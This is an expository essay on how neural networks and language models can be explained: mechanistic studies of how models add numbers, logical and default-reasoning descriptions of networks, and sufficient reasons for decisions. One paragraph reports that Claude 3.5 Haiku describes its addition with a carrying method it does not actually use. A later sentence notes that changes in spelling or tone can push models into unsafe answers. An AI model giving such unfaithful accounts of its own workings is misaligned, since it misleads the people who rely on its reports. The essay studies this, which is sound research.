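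To find out what each feature does, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the ones that activated it. Diagonal lines in the plot mean that the feature depends on the sum. A regular grid means that it depends on something periodic in the two numbers, such as their last digits.

The features formed parallel pathways. One pathway estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers of roughly the right size activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates features for a sum near 92. Another pathway handles only last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for exactly this pair, which activates features for a sum ending in 5. (Ameisen and colleagues also describe a pathway of intermediate precision.) The results combine to give 95, the number near 92 that ends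 in 5. The procedure doesn't need to carry a 1 from the ones to the tens, because the size estimate already includes it.

Ameisen and colleagues show that the network needs a step like the feature for the pair "6 and 9". A feature becomes active when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. A feature that responded directly to any two digits that add up to 5 would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Together, these two pairs supply the same total input as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, since the same four digits occur in both cases. If the feature is above its threshold for both of the first two pairs, it must also be above it for at least one of the other two, where it should be inactive. The network therefore first identifies particular pairs, much as children memorise an addition table. Here the way the parts work limits which algorithms the network can carry out.

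The researchers tested the pathways by suppressing groups of features, setting them to the negative of their normal activation. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the last-digit pathway broke down, the size estimate stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 with high confidence, as one would expect if it had added 9 to 9 in the ones place. Suppressing the features for the final 9 produced 91 instead of the 92 one would expect by the same reasoning, and Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading too much into the exact numbers. Suppressing the features for the rough size of both numbers disabled the size pathway but did not affect the last digits.

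The feature for "6 and 9" was also active in texts without a plus sign. One was a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. Another was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 and 9", the model gave the year as 1998, as their account of the steps in plain sums had predicted.

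The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It described the schoolbook method, saying that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. But when they traced the answer 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before, which carry out a different method. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arises because the model learns to produce explanations by imitating those in its training texts, but learns to add separately, through whatever weight adjustments make its answers more accurate. Models give unreliable accounts of themselves in other cases too, but the mismatch is unusually clear for addition because researchers have traced the actual steps.

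The tracing method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from it for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are from those successes. The graph also describes the substitute network, which reproduces the model imperfectly. The interventions are the best evidence for the two pathways because they altered the original model. They show that the pathways matter to this sum, but not what share of the model's additions work the same way.

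### Adding by rotation

A different account starts from how models represent numbers. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) also used sums of numbers from 0 to 99, and studied three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-J answered 80.5% of the sums correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

They found that the models represent a number by its position along a line, which reflects its size, and its position on several circles, which have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 6, 36 and 96 have the same position, because the position depends only on the last digit. A line and a circle together make a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase.

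Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating, like the hand of a clock. To add 36 and 59 on the circle of ten, 0.6 of a turn for 36 plus 0.9 of a turn for 59 makes 1.5 turns, which ends at 5. On the circle of 100, the turns are 0.36 and 0.59, which add up to 0.95 and end at 95. A perfectly precise model would need only the circle of 100. But 95 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees apart on that circle, compared with 36 degrees on the circle of ten, so the smaller circles help rule out nearby wrong answers.

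In GPT-J, a few attention heads, which move information between tokens, copy the helices of both numbers to the end of the prompt, mostly in layers 9 to 14. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. To test whether the model uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with a different first number, then overwrote its representation of that number with an idealised helix for the original one. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 when they pasted in the real activations. 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to complete 80% of the prompts. Replacing the inputs of these neurons with fitted, mostly periodic curves preserved about three quarters of the performance.

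They could not find the step that does the adding. A network can record an angle by its cosine and sine, and they suspect that the MLPs use an identity such as

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

but they did not manage to isolate this calculation in the model. The evidence is therefore better for the representations before and after the addition than for the addition itself. The helix of the sum also mattered less in Llama than in the other two models.

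Circles alone would be weak evidence that a model adds by rotation. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found periodic patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. They also trained a transformer (the usual design for language models) and an LSTM, an older design, on the same text. The LSTM had a stronger pattern at period 10 than the transformer, yet a simple classifier could read the last digit from the LSTM's representations no better than chance. The overwriting experiment supports the rotation account because it tests whether the model uses the circles.

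### Adding by rules of thumb

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of many narrow rules, rather than any single coherent procedure. They examined how individual neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 respond to addition, subtraction, multiplication and division prompts. For the prompt "226 − 68 =", one neuron activates because the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as the first number being even. No single neuron computes 158; the model gives that answer because many of these rules each raise its score a little.

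In the smaller Llama model, the researchers first located the attention heads and MLP layers involved in arithmetic, which account for 96% of the model's performance on it. Within the later MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough for correct answers. A program then compared each neuron's pattern with a list of rule types, and 91% of the neurons matched at least one. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems where the rule applies, and by less on other problems. The model still got many of the affected problems right, partly because other rules also made the correct answer more likely.

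The 91% is the share of important neurons that received a label, and a neuron only had to overlap with a rule by 60% to count. It doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour the labels explain. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people drew up the list of rules and that a model's own divisions may differ. Their finding about errors is more informative. Problems the model got wrong had more applicable rules, on average, than those it got right, but the rules gave the correct answer slightly less support. On this account, the model makes mistakes where the rules' combined support is weak, whereas a model that applied the schoolbook method faultlessly would make none.

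### Whether the accounts conflict

The studies found different procedures, but they differ more in what they examine than in which models they use. GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B appear in both, and the smaller Llama models are close relatives. A researcher examining a neuron would see "the answer ends in 5" as a rule of thumb, while one examining a whole layer would see it as a position on the circle of ten. Ameisen and colleagues compared their results with both accounts. They found broad agreement with the rules of thumb, and they describe the pathways in Haiku as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the rotation method. However, some important features, such as those for sums that begin with 9, have no simple description in terms of circles.

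Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, provide the best evidence that the accounts fit together. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ordinary sums and questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model represents the months on a circle of twelve, but it answers this question by adding 6 and 8 rather than by moving six places round the circle. Later layers then convert 14 into February. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions.

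Much of the adding takes place in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP. Without them, accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95% to 24%. With these 28 intact and the layer's other neurons switched off, it fell only to 86%. Individually, the neurons look like rules of thumb; one, for instance, responds when an even and an odd number add up to an odd one. But they fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the outputs within a group add up to an arrow that points to the sum's position on the corresponding circle. In this model at least, the rules of thumb together carry out the rotation.

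The neurons also offer a clue to the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two quantities. In the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one quantity from each of the two numbers, and Feucht and colleagues suspect this helps the model combine them. In ordinary sums, however, each quantity draws on both numbers. The circles also may not carry all the information, since the researchers had to magnify their changes tenfold to make the model change its answer.

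The same study shows how an explanation by steps can locate a mistake. The model gets questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong. The researchers copied activations from the months questions it had answered wrongly into ordinary sums, and in 63% of cases the model then gave the correct total (10 + 20 = 30 in this example). In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to turn the total into a month.

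Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, offer another account, in which separate groups of neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds digits. They gave the model 347 + 231 (578) and replaced the activations of the units group with those from 261 + 512 (773). The model then answered 573. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the units group changed only the units digit in 51% of additions. The equivalent figures were 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The groups cover on average 60% of the neurons in a layer. The main experiments also used only sums without carrying, in which each digit of the answer depends only on the digits in the same position. In such sums, a group of neurons that sets the hundreds digit may be hard to distinguish from one that estimates the size of the total.

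| Account of addition | Models | Evidence of how much it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size and last digit, side by side (Ameisen and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Suppressing either pathway in 36 + 59 left the other mostly intact |
| Rotation on circles (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | In GPT-J, fitted curves for 1% of neurons kept about 75% of the performance of the real values |
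| Rules of thumb (Nikankin and colleagues) | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and 70B | In Llama 3 8B, 91% of the most important neurons matched a rule |
| Separate digits (Baeumel and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B, Gemma 2 9B | In the Llama and OLMo models, swaps changed only the intended digit in 15 to 68.5% of additions |

The percentages measure different things, so we can't use them to decide which account is best. The rest of the dispute is partly about the word "algorithm". Nikankin and colleagues reserve it for a robust procedure that works on every input, which excludes a collection of rules that sometimes fails. If an algorithm is any ordered set of steps from input to output, Haiku has one. It identifies digits, then pairs of digits, then properties of the sum, although it does several things at once and estimates where a schoolchild would calculate exactly. Researchers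 can also test formally whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm, by comparing how interventions affect each.

### Whether a large network has a short algorithm

Adding two numbers is a small part of what a language model does. In *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network's millions of weights contain what it has learned about many kinds of object. If that knowledge cannot be compressed much, no description of the network's steps will be much shorter than the network itself. It would then be better to explain the network by its objective, architecture and learning rule, which can all be described briefly.

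Explanations of this kind can predict the direction of an effect without anyone looking inside the model. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* describes how R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues reasoned from the training objective, which is to predict the next token. They predicted that models would do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where this should make no difference. When they asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if it was 29, which is less common in writing.

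The main reply comes from small networks whose steps researchers have recovered. The classic case is modular addition, or arithmetic on a clock face, where five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a small network that was trained on a large table of such sums and at first seemed only to memorise them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that if training continues, the network can go a long time without apparent progress and then suddenly begin to answer sums it has never seen, an effect called "grokking". The network usually becomes simpler at the same time, on measures such as the length of its shortest description.

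In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the steps by which a small network adds numbers. The network places the numbers on circles and adds them by rotation. Kantamneni and Tegmark later based their hypothesis about larger models on this result. A trained network can therefore have an algorithm far shorter than its list of weights, and people can find it.

An explanation by objective and learning rule leaves out the procedure a network learns, as modular addition also shows. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that some small transformers trained on this task use a procedure they named "Pizza" rather than "Clock". Fu and colleagues trained networks on ordinary addition and found that, when the whole answer is a single token, the representations depend on the method used to update the weights. When the answer takes several tokens, the task itself favours circular representations.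 *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small network trained on multiplication represents the carry explicitly if the format puts a space before each digit of the answer. The researchers could tell what each way of training had produced only by examining the trained networks, although Lillicrap and Kording could still take these results as a reason to study training more closely.

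Modular addition is a favourable example because the network can learn a short solution. A language model also has to store facts such as the capitals of countries, which can't be produced by anything much shorter than a list. Lillicrap and Kording are probably right that no short algorithm could reproduce everything such a model does, but explaining how it adds doesn't require one. Haiku's method of addition includes a memorised table of digit pairs, and we can explain what the table is for without replacing it with anything simpler.

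## Explaining a system by rules and valid inferences, at the logical level

Claude 3.5 Haiku and a cash register add by different steps, but both give 95 for 36 + 59. For some purposes the steps don't matter. Someone whose loan application was rejected, for example, may only want to know which facts determined the decision. An explanation at the logical level can list these facts because it specifies which conditions are enough for an output, whatever steps the program takes to produce it.

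The main advantage of such an explanation is that it can be proved. A proof that a credit program refuses everyone who has neither an income nor a guarantor covers every application the program could receive, whereas testing it on a thousand applications shows only how it treats those thousand. The experiments on addition can't give this assurance either, because they only show what a network does with the inputs that researchers tried.

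### From relays to neurons

In the late 1930s Claude Shannon, then a student at MIT, showed that the algebra of logic describes circuits of relays, which are switches that an electric current opens and closes. Two switches in series act as "and", because current passes only if both are closed, while two in parallel act as "or", because current passes if either is closed. Engineers could then improve a circuit on paper by simplifying its formula. A circuit for "(A and B) or (A and C)" needs four switches, but the equivalent formula "A and (B or C)" needs only three. The proof of equivalence guarantees that the two circuits behave the same way for all eight combinations of A, B and C.

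In 1943 the neuroscientist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts did something similar for nerve cells. According to *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), their main contribution was to join propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", to Alan Turing's mathematical notion of computation. Their model neuron is either on or off, and it turns on when enough of its inputs are on. Suppose that a neuron has two inputs, *a* and *b*, each of which is 1 when on and 0 when off, and that its threshold is 2. The neuron turns on if

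*a* + *b* ≥ 2

Only the inputs 1 and 1 meet this condition, so the neuron is an AND gate. With a threshold of 1, the same neuron would be an OR gate. If some inputs can also keep a neuron off, and one neuron is always on, networks of these neurons can carry out any operation of propositional logic.

A logical description of a device covers everything that follows from its rules, including conclusions that the device doesn't compute. In *Exploring structures of inferential mechanisms through simplistic digital circuits*, Sileno and Dessalles (2025) compare an AND gate with the rule "if *a* and *b*, then *p*". In standard logic this rule is equivalent to its contrapositive, "if not *p*, then not *a* or not *b*". The contrapositive is true of the gate, since at least one input is off whenever the output is off. But the gate can't make this inference, because signals run only from the inputs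 to the output, and an output that is off doesn't determine which input is off. To support inference in the other direction as well, an engineer would have to add a circuit that outputs "not *b*" given "*a*" and "not *p*", and another that outputs "not *a*" given "*b*" and "not *p*".

### Networks that reason by default

Shannon's circuits follow rules that have no exceptions, but people often reason with rules that do. Most people who are told that an animal is a bird conclude that it can fly, then withdraw the conclusion when they learn that it is a penguin. This is a *default inference*, which rests on what is normally the case and can be overturned by further information. Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic because adding premises can remove conclusions, which never happens in standard logic.

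In *Nonmonotonic inferences in neural networks*, Balkenius and Gärdenfors (1991) proposed a way to read default inferences off a network. A fact corresponds to a pattern of activity across the units. To find out what the network infers from a fact, one keeps that fact's pattern active and waits until the activity stops changing. The network infers every fact whose pattern is active at that point.

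The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb studied *inhibition nets*, a simple kind of network in which this works especially well. Each node is on or off. Some connections turn nodes on, and others block a connection between two nodes without affecting the nodes themselves. Leitgeb's *Nonmonotonic Reasoning by Inhibition Nets II* gives an example with four nodes (and a fifth that is always on and has no effect here). Node 1 turns on nodes 2 and 3. Node 4 blocks the connection from node 1 to node 2. "Bird" corresponds to node 1 alone, "can fly" to nodes 1 and 2, "has wings" to nodes 1 and 3, and "penguin" to nodes 1 and 4.

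If the input is "bird", node 1 turns on nodes 2 and 3, and nothing changes after that. The patterns for flying and for wings are both active, so the net infers that the bird can fly and has wings. If the input is "penguin", nodes 1 and 4 are on from the start. Node 4 blocks the connection to node 2, and the net settles with nodes 1, 3 and 4 on. It still infers that the animal has wings, but it now infers that the animal can't fly, because Leitgeb lets the nodes outside the pattern for flying, nodes 3 and 4, stand for its negation. The net makes these inferences without a node for "normal bird" or "exception".

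An inference relation that can lose conclusions might seem to obey no laws at all. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, observed that researchers had nearly always described nonmonotonic reasoning by the law it breaks, and set out to identify laws that it keeps. Researchers can check whether a network's inferences obey them:

| Law | Example | Whether networks obey it |
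|---|---|---|
| And | If birds normally fly and birds normally have wings, then birds normally fly and have wings | Yes, in both kinds of network |
| Cut | If birds normally have wings, and birds with wings normally fly, then birds normally fly | Guaranteed in Leitgeb's nets if they settle, but not in all of Balkenius and Gärdenfors' |
| Cautious monotony | If birds normally have wings and normally fly, then birds with wings normally fly | As for cut |
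| Or | If birds normally lay eggs and reptiles normally lay eggs, then animals that are birds or reptiles normally lay eggs | Guaranteed only in nets that meet a further condition |
| Monotonicity | If birds normally fly, then birds that are penguins normally fly | Guaranteed only in nets without inhibitory connections |

Leitgeb proved that every inhibition net without loops settles into a single state for each input, and that its inferences obey a set of laws that includes cut and cautious monotony. Leitgeb also proved the converse, that for any consistent set of defaults that obeys these laws, one can build a net that draws exactly those inferences. Nets with loops may never settle. In another of Leitgeb's examples, one input makes two nodes switch on and off together forever, so the net reaches no conclusion.

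Balkenius and Gärdenfors found a network in which timing matters in a different way. Units 1 and 4 excite each other. Unit 1 weakly excites unit 2, unit 4 strongly excites unit 3, and units 2 and 3 strongly inhibit each other. If unit 1 is the input, unit 2 becomes active before unit 4 can activate unit 3, and then keeps unit 3 off. If unit 4 is the input, unit 3 becomes active first and keeps unit 2 off. The network infers 4 from 1 and 1 from 4, yet the two inputs lead to incompatible conclusions. One can still list these inferences, but only the order of events explains why two facts that imply each other have different consequences.

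The problem disappeared in simulations where an excitatory input has less effect on a unit as the unit nears full activity, and an inhibitory input has less effect as the unit nears zero. With this change, the same four units settled into the same state from either input. Balkenius and Gärdenfors suspected that all networks of this type obey the law, but only simulations supported this.

### Statements about trained networks

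Leitgeb's nets have nodes that are only on or off, and someone has to design their connections. *A preferential interpretation of MultiLayer Perceptrons in a conditional logic with typicality* (Alviano, Bartoli and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to trained networks with graded activations. It treats each unit as a category, and the more strongly an input activates the unit, the more it belongs to that category. The inputs that activate the unit most strongly count as typical members, which gives a statement such as "typical students are young" a precise meaning. The weights leading to a unit act as defaults of different strengths. In the paper's example, the weights towards being a typical student are 80 for being young, 90 for having classes and −20 for having a scholarship.

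Alviano and colleagues checked statements of this form on networks trained to recognise basic emotions. Checking a statement against a fixed set of inputs, such as the training data, is fairly quick, but the result holds only for those inputs. They also used a slower method that works from the weights, with activations rounded to a limited number of values. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that checking whether propositional rules hold for all of a network's inputs is co-NP-complete, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case.

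A proof about a network applies only to the weights it had at the time, so it may no longer hold after the network learns. Schultz Kisby, Blanco and Moss (2024), in *What Do Hebbian Learners Learn?*, address this problem for one simple learning rule, which strengthens the connections between units that are active together. They show how to translate any statement in their logic about the network after learning into a statement about the network before it. The training of language models is much more complicated. d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, point out that engineers can set a network's weights so that it provably follows certain rules, but that it may stop following them when training continues. Engineers can instead add a term to the loss function that penalizes breaking the rules. The network then tends to follow them, but this is not guaranteed,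 and sometimes it satisfies them under an interpretation that nobody intended.

Some logical statements hold whatever the network's weights are. For example, a classifier that outputs only the highest-scoring label never calls an image both a cat and a dog, but this explains little about how it treats cats. D'Avila Garcez and Odense warn that someone free to assign any meanings can read any set of rules into any network, so that "all neural networks represent all possible logical knowledge". A logical description is informative only if its meanings fit the data the network deals with, and d'Avila Garcez and Odense note that researchers have no general conditions for ensuring this.

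Recent work on default reasoning in language models often tests the models' answers instead. *DERELAB* (2026) generates problems from graphs of things that typically have or typically lack some property. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses only inferences from premises stated in the question, to exclude background knowledge. A high score on such tests would not show that a model's internal states satisfy the laws in the table. Those laws are also not a reliable guide to human reasoning, since people often resist a default inference about an individual that is already an exception to some other default.

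### The facts that suffice for a decision

Another approach avoids assigning meanings to internal states. It explains single decisions using only the system's inputs, whose meanings are usually clear. The computer scientists Adnan Darwiche and Joao Marques-Silva and their colleagues have done much to develop it. A *sufficient reason* for a decision is a minimal set of input features that, held fixed, guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. Dropping any feature from the set removes the guarantee. Marques-Silva and others call this an "abductive explanation".

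Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant either has a guarantor or has both an income and no earlier default (a failure to repay a debt). The bank refuses an applicant who has no income, no default and no guarantor. The sufficient reason for the refusal is {no income, no guarantor}, because the bank refuses anyone who has neither, whether or not they have defaulted. The applicant's clean repayment record is therefore not part of the reason. Both facts in the reason are needed, because some people without a guarantor get loans, and so do some people without an income.

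| Income | Earlier default | Guarantor | Decision | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | refuse | {no income, no guarantor} |
| yes | yes | no | refuse | {default, no guarantor} |
| no | yes | no | refuse | {no income, no guarantor} and {default, no guarantor} |
| yes | no | no | approve | {income, no default} |
| yes | no | yes | approve | {income, no default} and {guarantor} |

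In the first case, changing either fact in the reason reverses the decision, so the applicant could find a job or a guarantor. Changing one fact in a sufficient reason doesn't always reverse the decision. In the third case, {no income, no guarantor} is again a sufficient reason, but finding a job would not help, because the default would still lead to a refusal. Someone who wants to know how to get the loan therefore needs either every sufficient reason for the refusal or a counterfactual explanation.

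The guarantee also depends on which combinations of features count as possible. If nobody without an income can have a guarantor, {no income} alone is a sufficient reason in the first case, even though the bank's rule has not changed.

### Finding a sufficient reason in a network

A short rule can be checked by hand, but a trained network contains no such rule to read. Researchers therefore use a solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy a set of conditions or proves that there are none. The loan rule fits into a network small enough to show how this works. Let *I*, *D* and *G* be 1 if the applicant has an income, a default and a guarantor, and 0 otherwise. The network approves the loan if

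max(0, *I* − *D*) + *G* ≥ 1

For the applicant who has none of the three, the search begins with all the features fixed at 0, which guarantees a refusal. It then frees one feature at a time. When it frees *D*, the solver looks for a value of *D* that leads to approval. It considers two cases for the unit max(0, *I* − *D*). If the unit is active, 0 − *D* must be greater than 0, which is impossible because *D* can't be negative. If the unit is inactive, the total is 0 and the bank refuses. No value of *D* leads to approval, so *D* stays free. When the search frees *I*, the solver finds that *I* = 1 and *D* = 0 lead to approval, so the search fixes *I* at 0 again. The same happens with *G*. The features that remain fixed are the absence of an income and the absence of a guarantor.

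The result can depend on the order of the search. For an applicant with no income, a default and no guarantor, freeing *I* first yields {default, no guarantor}, while freeing *D* first yields {no income, no guarantor}. Both sets are minimal, but in a larger problem one minimal set may have many more members than another.

Each unit of this kind has two cases for the solver to check. Twenty units give about a million combinations, and every further unit doubles the number. Good solvers rule out many combinations at once, but *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that answering such questions about neural networks is NP-complete, so no known method is quick for every network. Existing methods also have to answer roughly one question per input feature, which means three for the loan rule and about a thousand for an image of 32 by 32 pixels, if each pixel counts as one feature.

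To save time, researchers replace the network with a simpler approximation. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* simplifies the network so that any set of features sufficient for the simplified version is also sufficient for the original. *FAME* (2026) uses abstract interpretation, which calculates with ranges of possible values instead of exact ones. If even the highest possible score is too low for approval, the network must refuse. However, the ranges can be too wide. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, then *x* − *x* is always 0, but a calculation that treats the two terms separately gives a range from −1 to 1. The method may then fail to show that a feature is irrelevant, and keep it in the explanation. The remaining features are still sufficient, but the set may not be minimal. *FAME* also provides a way to measure how far from minimal its explanations could be.

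With this method, *FAME* produced the first such explanations for a ResNet, a standard design for deep image classifiers, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures. Exact methods are impractical at that size. The approach had scaled about this far by 2026, and a language model with billions of parameters is much larger. For image networks, researchers also commonly weaken the guarantee by letting the free pixels vary only within a limited range around their actual values. Even with a rigorous proof, a list of pixels is harder to understand than "no income, no guarantor".

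Unlike LIME's list of influential features, a sufficient reason comes with a guarantee about the classifier itself. That seems worth computing for a small credit model. For a large network, the most one can get is a guarantee about a limited range of inputs.

### Mere implementation or mere approximation

Even where a logical description fits a network, we can ask how much it explains. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, whose levels of explanation the first section described, challenged the idea that neural networks are models of the mind. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* explains that symbolic systems have this ability to understand both sentences by construction. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the neural networks of the time lacked it. They added that a network with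 this ability would have it because it realised a symbolic system, and so would be a mere implementation of that system. On this view the rules and symbols explain thought, and a psychologist can ignore the network just as a programmer ignores circuits.

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, replied that the exact laws are those that govern the activity of the units. Symbolic rules only approximate them, much as Newton's mechanics approximates modern physics. The approximation is good in some conditions and poor in others, and one has to look at the units to find out why.

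Leitgeb's nets don't fit either view well. Their inferences obey the laws of default reasoning exactly, so the laws are more than an approximation. But unlike a classical reasoning program, the nets don't store rules or apply them to symbols. Balkenius and Gärdenfors compare their networks to a person who bids at an auction by raising a hand, where "bidding" and "raising a hand" both correctly describe the same action. Blutner (2004), in *Nonmonotonic Inferences and Neural Networks*, similarly regards symbolism as a high-level description of a class of networks.

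However, the argument about dogs and cats still applies to these networks. Balkenius and Gärdenfors represent a combination of facts by superimposing their patterns. If "dogs", "chase" and "cats" each have a pattern, superimposing the three gives the same result whichever animal does the chasing. One could use separate units for "dogs as chasers" and "dogs as chased", but then a system that understood one sentence would not automatically understand the other. The exact results concern whole statements joined by "and", "or" and "not", whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is about structure inside a statement.

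Other networks support Smolensky's view. *Propositional Non-Monotonic Reasoning and Inconsistency in Symmetric Neural Networks* (Pinkas, 1991) showed that *penalty logic* can describe any network whose connections are equally strong in both directions. In this logic, each statement has a penalty for breaking it, and the best conclusion is the one with the lowest total penalty. Suppose the penalty is 1 for breaking "birds fly" and 10 for breaking "penguins don't fly". The best conclusion about a penguin is then that it doesn't fly, because the penalty is 1 rather than 10. The total penalty corresponds to the network's energy, a quantity that falls as the network settles. But the network may get stuck in a state from which every small change raises the energy, even though another state has lower energy. Penalty logic still gives the best conclusion in that case, but only the path the network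 took can explain why it reached a different one.

Language models routinely combine familiar concepts in new ways, which Fodor and Pylyshyn thought would require symbols. But *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* also reports lapses that would not be expected of a system of rules. Changes in capitalisation, spelling or tone can lead a model to give unsafe answers to dangerous requests, and both people and language models judge the validity of an argument less accurately when their knowledge of the world interferes. The paper therefore treats symbolic systems as descriptions, at Marr's computational level, of the problems that minds and networks have to solve, and expects networks to give the better account of the process. This view is closer to Smolensky's than to Fodor and Pylyshyn's, and the lapses make it the more plausible one for language models.

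Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, rejects the phrase "mere implementation". An algorithm can run only on an architecture with suitable components, such as a memory that can store its symbols, and only some kinds of hardware can provide them. Evidence about hardware is therefore evidence about which representations and algorithms a system can have. Piccinini concludes that brains don't run a digital language of thought. Haiku's addition is a small parallel in an artificial network, because the way its features sum their inputs ruled out one simple way of finding the last digit.

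### What a proof about inputs leaves out

Sufficient reasons avoid much of this dispute because they don't depend on whether a network contains symbols. A solver may have to consider every weight to find one, but the reason includes only inputs. Any two systems that make the same decisions therefore have the same sufficient reasons. For example, the small loan network has the same sufficient reasons as a program that looks up each decision in a list of all eight kinds of applicant.

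For the applicant with no income, a default and no guarantor, both {no income, no guarantor} and {default, no guarantor} are sufficient reasons. One program may check income first and, finding none, never read the repayment record, while another may check the record first and never read the income. Which of the two facts the program acted on therefore depends on the program, and no proof about inputs and outputs can establish it for an applicant who asks.

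The proof also does not show what an engineer would have to change. If the bank decided to ignore earlier defaults, the engineer would have to set the weight on *D* to zero in the network, whereas in the list the engineer would have to change only the entry for applicants with an income, a default and no guarantor.

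## Explaining a system by its beliefs, goals and reasons

An applicant who wants to know which fact the bank's program acted on is asking for the program's reason. People explain each other's actions in the same way, as when they say that someone took an umbrella because she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry. An *intentional explanation* accounts for what a machine did by the beliefs, goals and reasons that an observer ascribes to it. It adds to a logical description the claim that the system treats some of the statements it represents as true, aims to make others true, and acts accordingly.

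### Newell's principle of rationality

Explanations of this kind let people predict a system without knowing its program. Newell based the knowledge level on one law, the *principle of rationality*: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Suppose a delivery robot's goal is to take a parcel to the second floor, and it knows that the lift is broken and that a ramp leads there. From the principle, we can predict that it will take the ramp. The prediction is the same whether the robot's program stores the building as a grid, a list of rooms or a set of logical formulas.

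Other principles cover more complicated cases. If two ramps lead to the second floor, the robot may take either. If it also has the goal of saving its battery and only one ramp serves both goals, it takes that one. An observer can apply these principles because the robot's knowledge is about its surroundings, which the observer can examine too. The observer imagines being in the robot's place with the robot's goals and works out what to do.

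Newell defines knowledge by its role in such predictions, as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that the agent's behaviour follows from the principle. Knowledge in this sense is not a data structure in the machine's memory. Newell argues for this with the example of a chess player who wants to win. The player may need to know whether the queen can take a pawn, whether it could do so if the bishop moved, and so on without limit. No finite memory could list all these facts. A chess program instead has a finite description of the board and procedures that work out such facts when it needs them.

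Prediction fails when an agent's goals conflict and nothing ranks them. Newell's example is Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a princess's lover has to open one of two doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is the princess's beautiful rival, who would become his wife. The princess knows which is which and signals him to open one of them. An observer who knew everything she knew still couldn't work out which door she chose.

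Prediction also fails when an agent can't work out everything its knowledge implies, because the knowledge level treats it as knowing all the consequences. That assumption works well enough for predicting that people will find the bedroom in their own house, or that someone who knows arithmetic will be able to add a column of numbers, but not for predicting what a person knows after a brief look at some new mathematical axioms. Newell calls the knowledge level "radically incomplete" because whole ranges of behaviour make sense only at the symbol level below it. For example, the adding machine that drops the carry seems to know arithmetic, and only the steps it follows explain why it gets some sums wrong.

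The same idealisation affects what counts as learning. Dietterich, in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, separates programs whose knowledge changes from programs that only become more efficient. A chess program that learns to search faster will play better, but at the knowledge level it has learned nothing, because the rules it started with already implied the best moves.

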